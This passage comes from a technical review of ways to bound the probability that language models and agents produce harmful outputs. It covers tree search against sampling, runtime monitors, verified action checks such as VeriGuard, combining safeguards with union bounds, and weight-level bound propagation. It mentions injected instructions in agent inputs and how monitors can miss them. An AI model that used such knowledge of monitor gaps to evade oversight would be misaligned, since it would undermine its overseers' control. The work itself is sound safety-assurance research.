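| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 | 21% to 43% |
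| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 | 76% to 98% |

The intervals are narrow enough to separate some models. On these prompts, Gemma-3-12B's average probability of a toxic response is at least 68% and Qwen3-4B's is at most 32%, an order that sampling error could not reverse. The ranking depends on the task, since Qwen3-4B had the fewest risky prompts for toxicity but not for code.

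The average interval was at most 4.3 percentage points wide for privacy, 22 to 39 points for toxicity, and about 25 points for Qwen3-4B on code. Across all five models, the search left 6% of the privacy prompts, 21% of the toxicity prompts and 46% of the code prompts unresolved.

A prompt would count as "safe" here even if it leaked an address in one response out of eleven, a rate about 90,000 times a limit of one in a million.

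The verifier averaged 19 forward passes per prompt for privacy, 538 for toxicity and 1,139 for code. One verification took about two minutes for toxicity and code. With 32 running at a time, 300 prompts took under 25 minutes on one graphics processor (two for the 70-billion-parameter model). For toxicity, the classifier took 73% of the time because the verifier called it on every partial text.

Smaller tolerances make the intervals narrower, but slowly. These are the figures for Qwen3-4B:

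| Tolerance | Forward passes, code | Average width, code | Forward passes, toxicity | Average width, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 39 points | 82 | 27 points |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 25 points | 561 | 22 points |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 15 points | 4,068 | 18 points |

Cutting the tolerance tenfold takes five to seven times as many passes. In the last row, the 18 points of unresolved mass for toxicity are spread over more than a thousand texts per prompt, nearly all of them too improbable to matter individually.

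Changing the sampling settings makes a larger difference than lowering the tolerance. The main experiments used the model's full distribution at temperature 1. When BEAVER instead analysed Qwen3-4B at temperature 0.7, with top-p set to 0.8 and top-k to 20, the average width fell to 1.1 points for code and 3.6 for toxicity. Only 9 code prompts and 21 toxicity prompts were still open, and the search needed about 305 passes per prompt. These settings remove the long tail of improbable responses that makes the full distribution hard to cover. The number of risky prompts hardly changed for code and fell from 52 to 45 for toxicity. An operator who always uses such settings can therefore get much tighter bounds with less computation, but the bounds do not apply when someone downloads the weights and samples differently.

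### From single prompts to a population

A tree search covers one prompt at a time, so *BEAVER* combines it with random sampling to assess many prompts. For each task, it draws 300 prompts independently from a population of 4,096 to 10,000 combinations of a request with adversarial instructions. The number of risky prompts among the 300 gives a confidence bound on the share of risky prompts in the population.

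With 95% confidence, for every model, at least 42% of the privacy population is risky. For insecure code the figure is at least 27% for every model and 46% for Llama-3.3-70B. For toxicity it ranges from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B.

The bounds for each prompt are sound, but the prompts are chosen at random, so the final result is a confidence bound. This bound counts open prompts as not risky, so it is a valid lower bound on the risky share but not an upper bound. An upper bound has to come from the prompts certified as safe. For toxicity, Qwen3-4B had 142 of these, and the same calculation gives a lower bound of about 42% on the safe share of the population. The risky share is therefore between 14% and about 58%. Most of that range comes from open prompts, so drawing more prompts would not narrow it much.

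### Tree search against sampling

The main comparison is between BEAVER and a "sampling verifier", which draws complete responses at random and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. The sampling verifier's bounds are also sound, but it is inefficient because drawing the same response twice adds nothing to the sum, and each draw repeats the forward passes on its opening words.

For privacy, BEAVER and the sampling verifier classified almost the same prompts, but the sampling verifier used 13 times as many forward passes. For code, BEAVER certified 1.2 times as many risky prompts with about two-thirds as many passes. For toxicity, it certified 7.6 times as many with less than a quarter as many passes.

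The toxicity result partly reflects how each method counts probability. BEAVER classifies a text as soon as its opening is toxic, so it counts the probability of every possible continuation. The sampling verifier counts only the one complete response it drew, which may have a tiny probability. A sampling method that also counted toxic openings would probably have done much better.

Ordinary sampling with a confidence bound is a stronger baseline at a threshold of 10%. If a tester decides in advance to draw two responses and both are harmful, the 95% lower bound on the probability of harm is 22%. If the tester instead decides to draw 29 and all are harmless, the upper bound is below 10%. Drawing 29 responses of 32 tokens each takes at most 928 forward passes, fewer than BEAVER used on an average code prompt, and could show whether the probability of harm is above or below 10% for many prompts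 that BEAVER left undecided.

Each verdict from sampling has a 5% chance of error, so 15 of 300 verdicts could be wrong. For all 300 to be right with 95% confidence, the union bound requires 83 harmless responses per prompt instead of 29, or up to 2,656 passes. This is close to BEAVER's limit of 2,500 for these tasks. Sampling is therefore reasonable for common harms unless someone needs a bound with no statistical error.

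Even sound bounds depend on the probabilities the software reports. BEAVER repeated the same verification of Qwen3-4B and found that small variations in these probabilities changed 3 to 6 of 300 verdicts.

Tree search has a much clearer advantage when a few responses have most of the harmful probability. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) studies such a case. It estimates the probability that a model, given the start of a passage from its training data, will continue the passage almost word for word. Such a continuation can expose private information or infringe copyright.

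They use beam search, which moves through the tree one token at a time and keeps only the most probable partial texts at each step, here about 20. They then add up the exact probabilities of the continuations that are close enough to the original. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, three continuations qualified, with probabilities of 0.1477, 0.1431 and 0.0671, so the probability of an exact or near-exact copy was at least 0.3579. The exact copy alone had a probability of 0.1431.

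Cooper and colleagues compared beam search with sampling on another passage from the book. Beam search gave a sound lower bound of about 0.01, which was 89% of the average estimate from 10,000 samples, and took about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. Those 20 samples would most likely have contained no near-copy. They calculate that reliably estimating a probability of 0.001 would take about 100,000 samples.

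This works because a memorised passage has an unusually high probability, so the most probable texts tend to include it. There is no such reason to expect other kinds of harm among them. Beam search also discards most of the tree of possible responses, and the paper uses it only for lower bounds.

### Following the model's internal features

Nazeri and colleagues look for harmful responses so improbable that a search in order of probability would reach them late or never. Their algorithm uses the model's internal activations to decide where to look.

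For each prompt, they first collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless example responses from a model without safety restrictions. They run the model under test on both sets and subtract the average activations for the harmless set from those for the harmful set. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that they associate with harm. The search then scores each partial text by multiplying its probability by a measure of how closely its activations align with that direction. It expands the text with the highest score, and whenever the oracle flags a text, the search adds that text's exact probability to the lower bound. Half of the budget goes to this search, and the other half goes to extending promising texts with their most probable next tokens.

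If the direction is inaccurate, the bound may be weak, but it is still sound. The direction affects only the order of the search, and the algorithm adds a response's probability only if the oracle has labeled that response harmful.

The tests used requests for dangerous information and three models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Tree search and random sampling each had a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per setting. In most settings, sampling found no harm, so its lower bound was zero. Tree search usually gave a positive lower bound in those settings, from about 10⁻³⁴ to 10⁻⁶, though a few were smaller. For Phi-4 at the lowest temperature, tree search also found no harm.

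In one experiment, the search found an unlikely token that kept appearing among the model's ten most probable choices. Whenever the text included this token, harmful content followed. A developer could use this finding to retrain the model, even if the token's probability is negligible.

The upper bounds came from sampling, and in the settings without harmful samples they were roughly 0.04 to 0.28. They are this high because 1,000 tokens allow only about 11 to 95 responses. For Llama-3.2-3B at temperature 0.8, the probability of harm is at least 6 × 10⁻⁷ and, with high confidence, at most 0.049, which is about 80,000 times the lower bound.

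A lower bound as small as 10⁻³⁴ has little practical meaning by itself, because no deployment would be expected to produce the responses that the search found. The largest bound, 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, is more informative because it proves that Llama-3.2-3B exceeds a limit of one in a million on one prompt. Nazeri and colleagues computed this bound at temperature 0.4 with only the ten most probable tokens available at each step, so it does not apply to the full distribution.

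Where harm is common, sampling gives far better lower bounds than tree search. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1, a tenth of the sampled responses were harmful, which gave a lower confidence bound of 2.7%. Tree search gave a lower bound of only 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ because it found a few improbable harmful responses and missed the many ordinary ones that made up nearly all of the harm. Running both methods therefore gives the best chance of a good lower bound, and if sampling finds harm, its bound will probably be the more useful one.

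BEAVER also compares its search with its own version of Nazeri and colleagues' search. Both had the same budget and were tested on two models, using 50 prompts from each of two tasks. BEAVER's search certified more prompts as risky in all four cases, such as 47 against 20 for Gemma-3-12B on toxicity. The comparison used the 10% threshold, so it provides little evidence about very rare harm, which Nazeri and colleagues designed their method for.

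### Why danger is easier to prove than safety

Finding a single harmful response can make a lower bound useful. If the response has probability 0.002, the model exceeds a limit of one in a thousand, whatever the rest of the tree contains. To prove that the model stays below one in a thousand, a verifier has to classify more than 99.9% of the total probability as harmless. A limit of one in a million requires more than 99.9999%.

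If harm is permanent, the verifier can also classify harmful text sooner than harmless text. Once an opening is harmful, so are all of its continuations. But the search has to follow every harmless text to its end, because the next sentence may be harmful.

*BEAVER* tests the search on reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The experiment sampled 50 chains for each of 10 prompts and bounded the probability of a toxic answer after each chain. For one model, 301 of the 500 chains ended in a decision to refuse, and a person would expect nearly all of the answers that followed to be harmless. The search certified the answer as safe after one of these chains and as risky after 9. It could not certify the other 291 either way, because a refusal can be phrased in many ways, each with a probability below the tolerance.

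In the same experiment, the search did find dangers that reading the chain would have missed. For the same model, 164 chains contained draft code that passed the security check, but 80 of the answers that followed were certifiably risky. In the cases that the authors inspected, the draft stopped just before the line that the benchmark marks as insecure, and the answer included that line.

The computation needed to prove safety depends mainly on how many different responses share the probability. Entropy measures this spread. An entropy of one bit per token corresponds to a choice between two equally likely tokens at each position. Suppose a model has that choice at every position, and all its responses are harmless. The table compares the forward passes needed to search the whole tree with those needed to draw about 3 million samples, which give a 95% confidence bound of one in a million.

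| Response length | Whole tree | Random samples |
|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 65,535 | 48 million |
| 32 tokens | 4.3 billion | 96 million |
| 100 tokens | about 10³⁰ | 300 million |

For 16 tokens, the tree search takes hundreds of times less computation than sampling and gives an exact answer. For 32 tokens, it takes about 45 times as much computation as sampling, and for 100 tokens it is impossible. The tree doubles in size with every token, while the computation needed for sampling grows only in proportion to the length.

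Lower entropy changes the point at which sampling takes less computation than search. If only one position in four had two possible tokens and the rest had one, a 32-token response would have 256 versions, and a search could easily cover them all. This is why email addresses needed so few passes in BEAVER's experiments, and why a lower temperature and truncation helped so much. Multiple-choice answers, short database queries and commands from a fixed menu would be good targets for search for the same reason.

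Searching works poorly for free text of several hundred tokens, because even slight variation in each sentence produces more versions of the full response than any search can classify. *BEAVER* describes this growth with length as a limitation of the whole approach and leaves longer responses to future work.

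## Bounding harm over many steps of an agent

A bound on a single response covers one call to the model, but an agent makes many calls, and its input at each call depends on its earlier actions. A bound for a whole episode therefore needs either a per-step limit that holds after every history, like the 0.001 per round in the agent loop, or a description of how one step leads to the next. Researchers have written that description by hand for small environments and learned it from logs for larger ones. Others prove that the surrounding software will stop certain actions whatever the model outputs, so they don't need to predict the model's behavior.

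### A language model as the policy in a small environment

An ordinary model checker can analyse a language model's decisions if the environment has known rules and few states. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) starts from a Markov decision process and a requirement written in the probabilistic logic PCTL. One function turns each state into a prompt, and another reads an action from the model's answer. The tool asks the model for an action in the initial state, adds the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. This builds a Markov chain containing only the states the agent can reach, and the model checker Storm computes the probability of harm in that chain.

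One task, Frozen Lake, is a grid of 16 cells with four holes. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. The ice is slippery, so a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time and sideways otherwise. The prompt contains a description of the grid, the agent's position and an instruction to answer with a single word, such as "LEFT".

The tests covered five small open-weight models, with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and compared them with policies trained by reinforcement learning:

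| Harm | Language models | States reached | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling through the ice (Frozen Lake) | 0.96 to 0.98 for four models, 0 for one | 17 (4 for the model with 0) | 0.18, with 14 states |
| Running out of fuel (Taxi) | 1 for three models, 0 for two | 6 to 11 | 0, with 252 states |
| Going bankrupt (Stock Market) | 0.15 for one model, 0 for three, no result for one | 48 to 691 | 0, with 130 states |

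Most checks took less than twelve minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, needed over four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake and ran out of time on Stock Market.

A harm probability of 0 doesn't show that an agent can do its task. Mistral never fell through the ice, but it reached only four cells, and any route to the goal passes through at least seven. The numbers of states and transitions fit an agent that always tries to go up and slides back and forth along the top edge. The taxi's prompt mentioned only fuel and listed no action for picking up passengers, so a 0 in that row doesn't show that the taxi was useful either.

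These probabilities also leave out the model's own randomness. The software that ran the models gave no access to token probabilities, so Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds to make each model always give the same answer to the same prompt. This left the environment as the only source of randomness. Suppose that in some state a model picks a fatal action 1% of the time. A check with one fixed seed has a 99% chance of recording a harmless action there and missing the danger. With ordinary sampling, an agent has a 63% chance of taking the fatal action within 100 visits to that state.

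For one-word answers, this problem looks solvable. A search of the token tree could bound the probability of each word, and the interval models that Bacci and Parker built for neural controllers accept such bounds. The restriction to memoryless policies is harder to remove. In these tests the model's input is only the current state, whereas most agents' input also includes a record of what they have done. Each possible record is then a separate state, so 50 steps with two outcomes each give about 10^15 states.

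Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, removes the language model from the running system. The language model instead reads a description of the environment and the requirement, then writes the weights of a small neural network that acts as the policy. The network has at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons. It always picks the action with the highest score, so Storm's result covers all the randomness in the modelled system. Two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, each wrote three networks for each of three similar tasks. All 18 networks achieved the best probability that any policy can, which on Frozen Lake is a 0.822 probability of reaching the goal. The largest environment had 16,496 states.

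A high rate of good decisions does not bound harm, as one run shows. A taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel. The first network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states, but it met this requirement with probability 1 because the taxi never entered the other states. The language model then edited the weights using a list of the network's mistakes. This raised the share of optimal choices to 98.4%, but the taxi now failed the requirement every time because one of the remaining mistakes lay on its route. After Storm reported the failure, the language model repaired the network in one round.

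A verified result also may not hold when the task changes. When Gross gave a third job to six networks written for two jobs, four still succeeded with probability 1, but the other two succeeded with probability 0.

### A Markov chain learned from past runs

Nobody can write down the transition probabilities of an agent that browses the web or works in a kitchen, but they can be estimated from logs of past runs. Pro2Guard (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), a system later renamed ProbGuard, uses such logs to predict harm while an agent is running. The user first chooses predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the situation, such as "the fork is in the microwave" and "the microwave is on" for a household robot. Each combination of truth values is a state, and the state in which both statements are true is unsafe.

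The transition probabilities come from counting. If the logs contain nᵢ steps from state i, and nᵢⱼ of these lead to state j, the estimate is

(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

where kᵢ is the number of states that can follow i. Adding 1 to every count, a technique called Laplace smoothing, prevents a possible transition from getting probability 0 just because it is missing from the logs. Suppose three states can follow a certain state, and none of 20 logged steps from it leads to the unsafe one. The estimate is then 1/23, or 4.3%. This is not an upper bound, since the 95% upper confidence bound from the same 20 steps is 13.9%.

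The model checker PRISM then computes the probability of eventually reaching the unsafe state from every other state. In the fork example, this probability is 0.04 at the start and 0.34 once the fork is in the microwave. With a limit of 0.05, the monitor would intervene before the robot switches the microwave on.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues offer a guarantee that the learned chain is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which has an exact meaning. Let P be the true probability of reaching the unsafe state and Q the probability computed from the learned chain. The guarantee is that

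Pr(|Q − P| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where the outer probability is over the random choice of runs in the logs. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a computed value of 0.02 means that the true probability is at most 0.12, unless the logs are among the unlucky 5%. This is a confidence bound. Because ε is an absolute error, a guarantee with ε = 0.1 can never support a limit below 10%.

Even that accuracy requires between 185 and 1,016 runs for the driving tasks in the experiments without smoothing, and between 530 and about 100,000 for the household tasks with smoothing. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 runs for each task and acknowledge that this is too few for certification, so the risks their monitor computes are estimates.

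The chain also probably doesn't help with the bound itself. By Hoeffding's inequality, counting how many of 185 complete runs end in harm gives the same accuracy. The chain's advantage is that it gives a separate prediction for each state, so the monitor can react during a run.

The PAC guarantee assumes that the agent is a Markov chain over the chosen predicates, so that nothing else about its history affects what happens next. Suppose that in half of the runs where a robot puts a fork in the microwave, it has been told to heat the fork and always switches the microwave on. In the other half, it is tidying up and never switches the microwave on. The chain gives a risk of 50% in both cases, and more data would not correct this. Adding a predicate for the instruction would correct it, but each additional predicate can double the number of states, and every state needs its own data.

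The logs also cover only one agent and one mix of tasks. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues collect them before deployment and don't update them, so the guarantee no longer holds if the model, its tools or its users change. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page may cause behaviour that no logged run contains. The monitor's warnings also change the agent's behaviour, because they become part of its prompt.

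As a practical safeguard, the monitor can prevent a lot of harm at a considerable cost. These are the results for an agent based on GPT-4o-mini in simulated household tasks:

| Response when the predicted probability of staying safe is too low | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
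| Warn the agent below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented 94% of the unsafe outcomes but also 82% of the successes. Warning the agent was a better compromise, though one task in seven still had an unsafe outcome.

In a driving simulator whose driving software is not a language model, the monitor raised an alarm before the violation in all seven scenarios, up to 38.7 seconds ahead. But the longest warnings came at a setting where the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At the setting with no false alarms, it gave between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds of warning.

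Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, keeps updating the learned model as the agent works, and Storm rechecks it periodically. This should help when behaviour drifts, though only once the new behaviour has occurred often enough to change the counts. Koohestani demonstrates the method on an agent that repairs software, asking questions such as how likely the agent is to find a fix and how many steps it will need. Koohestani reports no measurements of safety, and developers have to define the states by hand.

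The probability of rare harm is hard to estimate with any chain learned from logs. If a transition has never happened in 1,000 visits to a state, smoothing gives it a probability of about one in a thousand, whether its true probability is one in a hundred thousand or one in a billion.

### Proofs about the software around the model

A proof can avoid every assumption about the model by treating its output as a worst-case choice. In this program, the software carries out an action only if a check approves it:

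```
while running:
    action := any action at all     # the model, worst case
    if allowed(action):
        execute(action)
```

Let the postexpectation be the indicator that the program has ever executed a forbidden action. The invariant is 0 in states where this has not yet happened and 1 in all others. If `allowed` rejects every forbidden action, no model output can raise the value from 0, so the invariant satisfies the condition for Park induction. The probability of a forbidden action is therefore 0 over any number of steps, for any prompt, temperature or attacker. The proof still holds if the model is changed, whereas a learned chain would be out of date.

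The difficult part is writing `allowed`. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) starts from a rule in plain English, such as a ban on e-mails to addresses outside the company. A language model turns the rule into a Python function and a set of formal constraints for the function to satisfy. The system asks the user about ambiguities, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available, and tests the function. A program verifier called Nagini then tries to prove that the function satisfies the constraints. If the proof fails, the language model gets the error and tries again.

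The proof covers only what the function does with the inputs it receives. While the agent is running, a language model fills in those inputs from the agent's data, and nothing checks that they are correct. If the model overlooks a blind-copy address, the function will approve an e-mail to a stranger, and the proof will still hold. The constraints may also be wrong, and Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to check them against the intended rule.

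VeriGuard reduced the attack success rate to 0.0% for all four models on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks such as malicious instructions hidden in an agent's input. The table shows how many tasks the agents still completed. The "simple guardrail" is a language model that reads the same information and decides directly whether an action breaks the rule.

| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Under attack, simple guardrail | Under attack, VeriGuard |
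|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 61.7% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 76.5% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 70.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 99.8% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

The simple guardrail also stopped every attack, so VeriGuard's advantage on this benchmark was completing 12 to 23 percentage points more tasks. Three of the four models still completed 9 to 15 points fewer tasks than they did without attacks.

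The benchmark doesn't measure the value of the formal proof. When Miculicich and colleagues added the stages one at a time, attack success had already fallen to 0% before the verification step. The proof might still matter for attacks that the benchmark doesn't include.

How many tasks the agent completes depends heavily on what happens after the check rejects an action. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed no tasks when a rejection ended the whole task, and 38.1% when only the rejected action was blocked. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan raised this to 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks then succeeded because nothing forced the agent to comply. When the tool call was also withheld, the attack success rate fell back to 0.0% and the agent completed 63.3% of tasks.

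A verified check can still make mistakes. On Mind2Web-SC, a benchmark that bars certain users from certain web activities, VeriGuard with GPT-4o missed 1% of the forbidden actions, and about 9% of the actions it blocked should have been allowed. These errors presumably come from the constraints or the inputs, which the proof does not cover. Bensalem and colleagues cite a rule recall of 90.1% for ShieldAgent, a different system that extracts rules from policy documents, which means it misses about one in ten of the rules it should identify.

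Translating ordinary language into formal terms may well be a bigger obstacle than the proofs. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor for breaches of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The monitor reuses existing verification software and adds a new method for turning an agent's conversation into a list of events, each labelled with the kind of data involved and the purpose of using it.

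Any such check can rule out only what somebody has specified. Putting a fork in a microwave and switching the microwave on are each harmless alone, so a check applied to one action at a time allows both. A check that also takes earlier actions as input can block the second, but only if its author anticipated the combination. It's much harder to write a rule against bad advice or a subtle bug in a program. Bounding the harm that an agent causes through permitted actions requires another method, such as random sampling.

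### Combining the bounds

An agent will usually need several safeguards, each supported by a different kind of evidence. Assume-guarantee contracts make these safeguards easier to combine. A contract specifies what a component guarantees and what must be true of its inputs for the guarantee to hold. If each component's guarantee establishes what the next one assumes, the contracts form a chain. Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, developed an early probabilistic version, which lets engineers analyse the reliability of each part separately and then combine the results.

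Suppose an agent is safe in an episode if three layers all do their job, which they do with probability 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. By the union bound, at least one fails with probability at most

0.01 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.06

so the agent is safe with probability at least 0.94. This requires no assumption about how the failures are related. If they never coincide, 0.94 is exact. If they overlap as much as possible, the true figure is 0.97, the reliability of the weakest layer.

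Now suppose that 0.98 is the probability that the second layer works given that the first has worked, and that 0.97 is conditional on both of the others. The probability that all three work is then exactly

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.941

Again, the layers need not be independent. Independence would matter only if someone multiplied the unconditional figures.

Conditional probabilities help more when early layers make later layers' jobs easier. Bensalem and colleagues give the example of a care robot with three layers that work with assumed probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. The union bound guarantees only a 0.77 probability of safety. If the first layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, the conditional probabilities for the other two might be 0.94 and 0.96, and the robot is then safe with probability 0.857.

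They also propose an intermediate bound, which adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together. This is not a valid lower bound, because it ignores the cases in which all three fail. In their example it gives 0.830, above the 0.826 they get from the exact formula with the same inputs. Adding back only two of the three pairs always gives a valid lower bound, which is 0.81 here.

The arithmetic is different for redundant safeguards, where harm occurs only if all of them fail. Suppose one detector misses personal data 1% of the time and another misses it 2% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 0.02% of the time. If the second misses everything that the first does, both miss it 1% of the time, 50 times as often. Two detectors built on similar language models could easily miss the same cases.

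*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes upper bounds on the probability that an agent violates a policy. Users write the policies in Datalog, a logic programming language, so a policy can combine many uncertain checks. The bounds hold for any correlation between the checks' errors, but they are only as reliable as the error rates that users supply. On benchmarks for agents that use terminals and other tools, the method gave a better trade-off between security and usefulness than earlier methods.

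Each layer's reliability must also be measured. Bensalem and colleagues argue that standard statistics does not apply, because each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps. But whole runs can be independent if the model and software are fixed and the tasks are drawn at random. A tester can then count the runs in which a layer failed and use the ordinary binomial bound. For three such bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs a confidence level of about 98.3%.

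If testers can tell which whole runs were safe, they can bound the system's failure rate directly, often more tightly than by summing separate bounds. Combining separate bounds is more useful when a proof covers one of the layers, or when engineers want to replace one layer without retesting the others. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) combines the guarantees proved for each module through which an agent acts, and extends them to any agent, provided that the modules are properly isolated. If a payment provider changes its access policy, for example, an operator can trace which guarantees depended on the old policy.

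The numbers in these examples are far from one harm in a million episodes. The union bound gives that limit only if the failure probabilities of all the layers add up to no more than 0.000001. A proved check can contribute 0 to this sum if its specification and inputs are right, but every layer that relies on testing alone would need millions of runs without a failure.

### Does an agent need three layers?

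Bensalem and colleagues claim that a safe agent needs at least three layers. The first compares the plan with the user's intentions and the applicable rules before the agent acts. The second checks that current conditions are within the range for which engineers certified the system. The third enforces physical limits, such as a maximum force, while the robot moves. The researchers argue that a single check before the agent acts would lack necessary information, because the state of the world is unknown until the sensors report it and the robot's path doesn't exist until it moves.

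This is a good reason to check more than once, but it doesn't establish that three layers is the minimum. Bensalem and colleagues examine every way of merging two of the layers and conclude that each either leaves something unchecked or does the missing check inside another component. They count the second kind as a three-layer design, so no two-layer design could refute the claim.

They also reject advance guarantees about movement, because these depend on a model of the world or are too cautious to be practical. But certificates for neural controllers do bound the risk of a whole trajectory in advance, and for a few small systems with known dynamics they certify success with probability 99.9999%. The argument is even weaker for an agent that only edits files, because there is no moving arm to control and one check just before each command can read both the command and the current contents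 of the disk.

Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that three checks in a row may be too slow for fast control, so they restrict the proposal to agents that have time to plan. They also acknowledge that the contracts don't require the agent to accomplish anything, so a layer that blocked every action would satisfy them. They cite VeriGuard as evidence that safety need not reduce usefulness much, although three of its four models lost 9 to 15 points.

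The design also covers only one agent at a time. When several agents work together, one can mislead another with a series of messages that contain no forbidden instruction, and none of the three layers is designed to catch this. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that traces each instruction back to a person with the authority to give it.

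## Bounding rare outputs from the network's weights

Checking an agent's actions can't rule out some harms, such as bad advice, so a bound on them has to come from the probabilities the network assigns to its outputs. Random sampling and tree search can bound the harm for only one prompt at a time, so neither can give a worst-case guarantee for a prompt template with a trillion versions. But the weights determine what the model does on every version, so analyzing the weights might produce one bound that covers them all.

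### Carrying ranges through the layers

Bound propagation starts with a range for each number that enters the network. From these it calculates a range for every neuron in the first layer, then the second, and so on up to the logits, which are the tokens' scores. Suppose a neuron outputs 2x − y + 1, or 0 if that is negative, where x is between 0 and 1 and y is between 2 and 3. The sum is at most 1 (when x = 1 and y = 2) and at least −2 (when x = 0 and y = 3), so the output is between 0 and 1 for every allowed input.

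The last step is the softmax. A harmful token's probability is highest when its own score is as high as possible and all the other scores are as low as possible:

p(harmful) ≤ exp(highest harmful score) / (exp(highest harmful score) + Σ exp(lowest other scores))

In a vocabulary of two tokens, if the harmful token's score is at most 0 and the safe token's score is at least 5, the harmful token has probability at most 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.007. If a less precise analysis of the same network loosens each limit by 3, the harmful score is at most 3 and the safe score at least 2, and the bound rises to 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Because the softmax uses exponentials, this total loosening of 6 multiplies the bound on the odds by e⁶, or about 400. Proving a limit of one in a million for two tokens requires proving that the safe score exceeds the harmful score by at least 13.8.

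Ranges become loose because they ignore how neurons depend on each other. If y always equals x + 2 in the example, the sum is x − 1, which is never positive. The neuron then always outputs 0, but its calculated range still goes up to 1. The next layer combines many such ranges and adds looseness of its own. More careful methods track linear relations between neurons, which takes more computation and still leaves some looseness. Transformers are especially difficult because their attention layers multiply numbers that both depend on the input, and then apply a softmax inside the network.

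Even a tight bound of this kind covers only one token at one position. That may be enough for an agent if a single token starts an irreversible command, such as a payment. In free text, harm rarely depends on one token, and a bound on the tenth token has to cover every input that includes anything the model might have written in the first nine.

Most work on verifying networks concerns fixed outputs rather than probabilities. In *Make Sure You're Unsure*, Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) extended verification to probabilistic specifications, in which the inputs or the network may be random. They tested their method on image classifiers, which are far smaller than today's language models.

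### Single layers of real language models

By September 2026, verifiers could handle individual layers of small language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) reports results mainly for GPT-2, but also for larger models such as Llama 3.2 1B.

Ladner and Althoff prove a property about interpretation, not harm. Researchers who want to understand a model often replace part of a layer's computation with a simpler network whose neurons have readable labels. Ladner and Althoff bound how much the replacement's output can differ from the original's for any input in a given region. In principle, such a region can contain every version of a sentence that synonyms allow, which is a trillion sentences if each of twelve words has ten choices.

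The certified difference was fairly small for GPT-2's early layers and grew in later ones. The largest difference found by deliberate attacks also grew, so looseness in the proof doesn't fully explain the increase. Fine-tuning one stand-in with a penalty for large certified differences cut the bound by about 90%.

These proofs don't yet combine into a statement about the whole model. Carrying the full set of synonyms through the earlier layers often gives a region too large to be useful. Ladner and Althoff instead build each layer's region around activations they have observed, so other versions of the sentence might fall outside it. They propose checking that each block's possible outputs fit inside the next block's region. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the region they used was about five times too small to pass this check.

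Part of the difficulty is that models can be sensitive to small changes in wording. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's most likely next token in 21% of cases. If a model behaves differently on two prompts, no analysis can prove a tight bound that covers both. Ladner and Althoff suggest retraining blocks of the model to make them steadier, but have not tried this on a full model.

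### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Bound propagation treats every network alike, but a proof might be able to ignore most of a network's details if we know how that network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a transformer with one layer and one attention head, whose task is to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 copies, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

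They sought a lower bound on expected accuracy over all possible inputs, E[f] ≥ b. If f is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the probability of an error is at most 1 − b.

The network's method turned out to be simple. It pays about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the number one below it, so the largest number gets most of the attention, and it copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. One of the proofs therefore considers only sequences with at most three different numbers and assumes the worst about their order. It also checks the parts of the network separately. Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation:

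| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy | Errors not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 0.08% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 29.8% |

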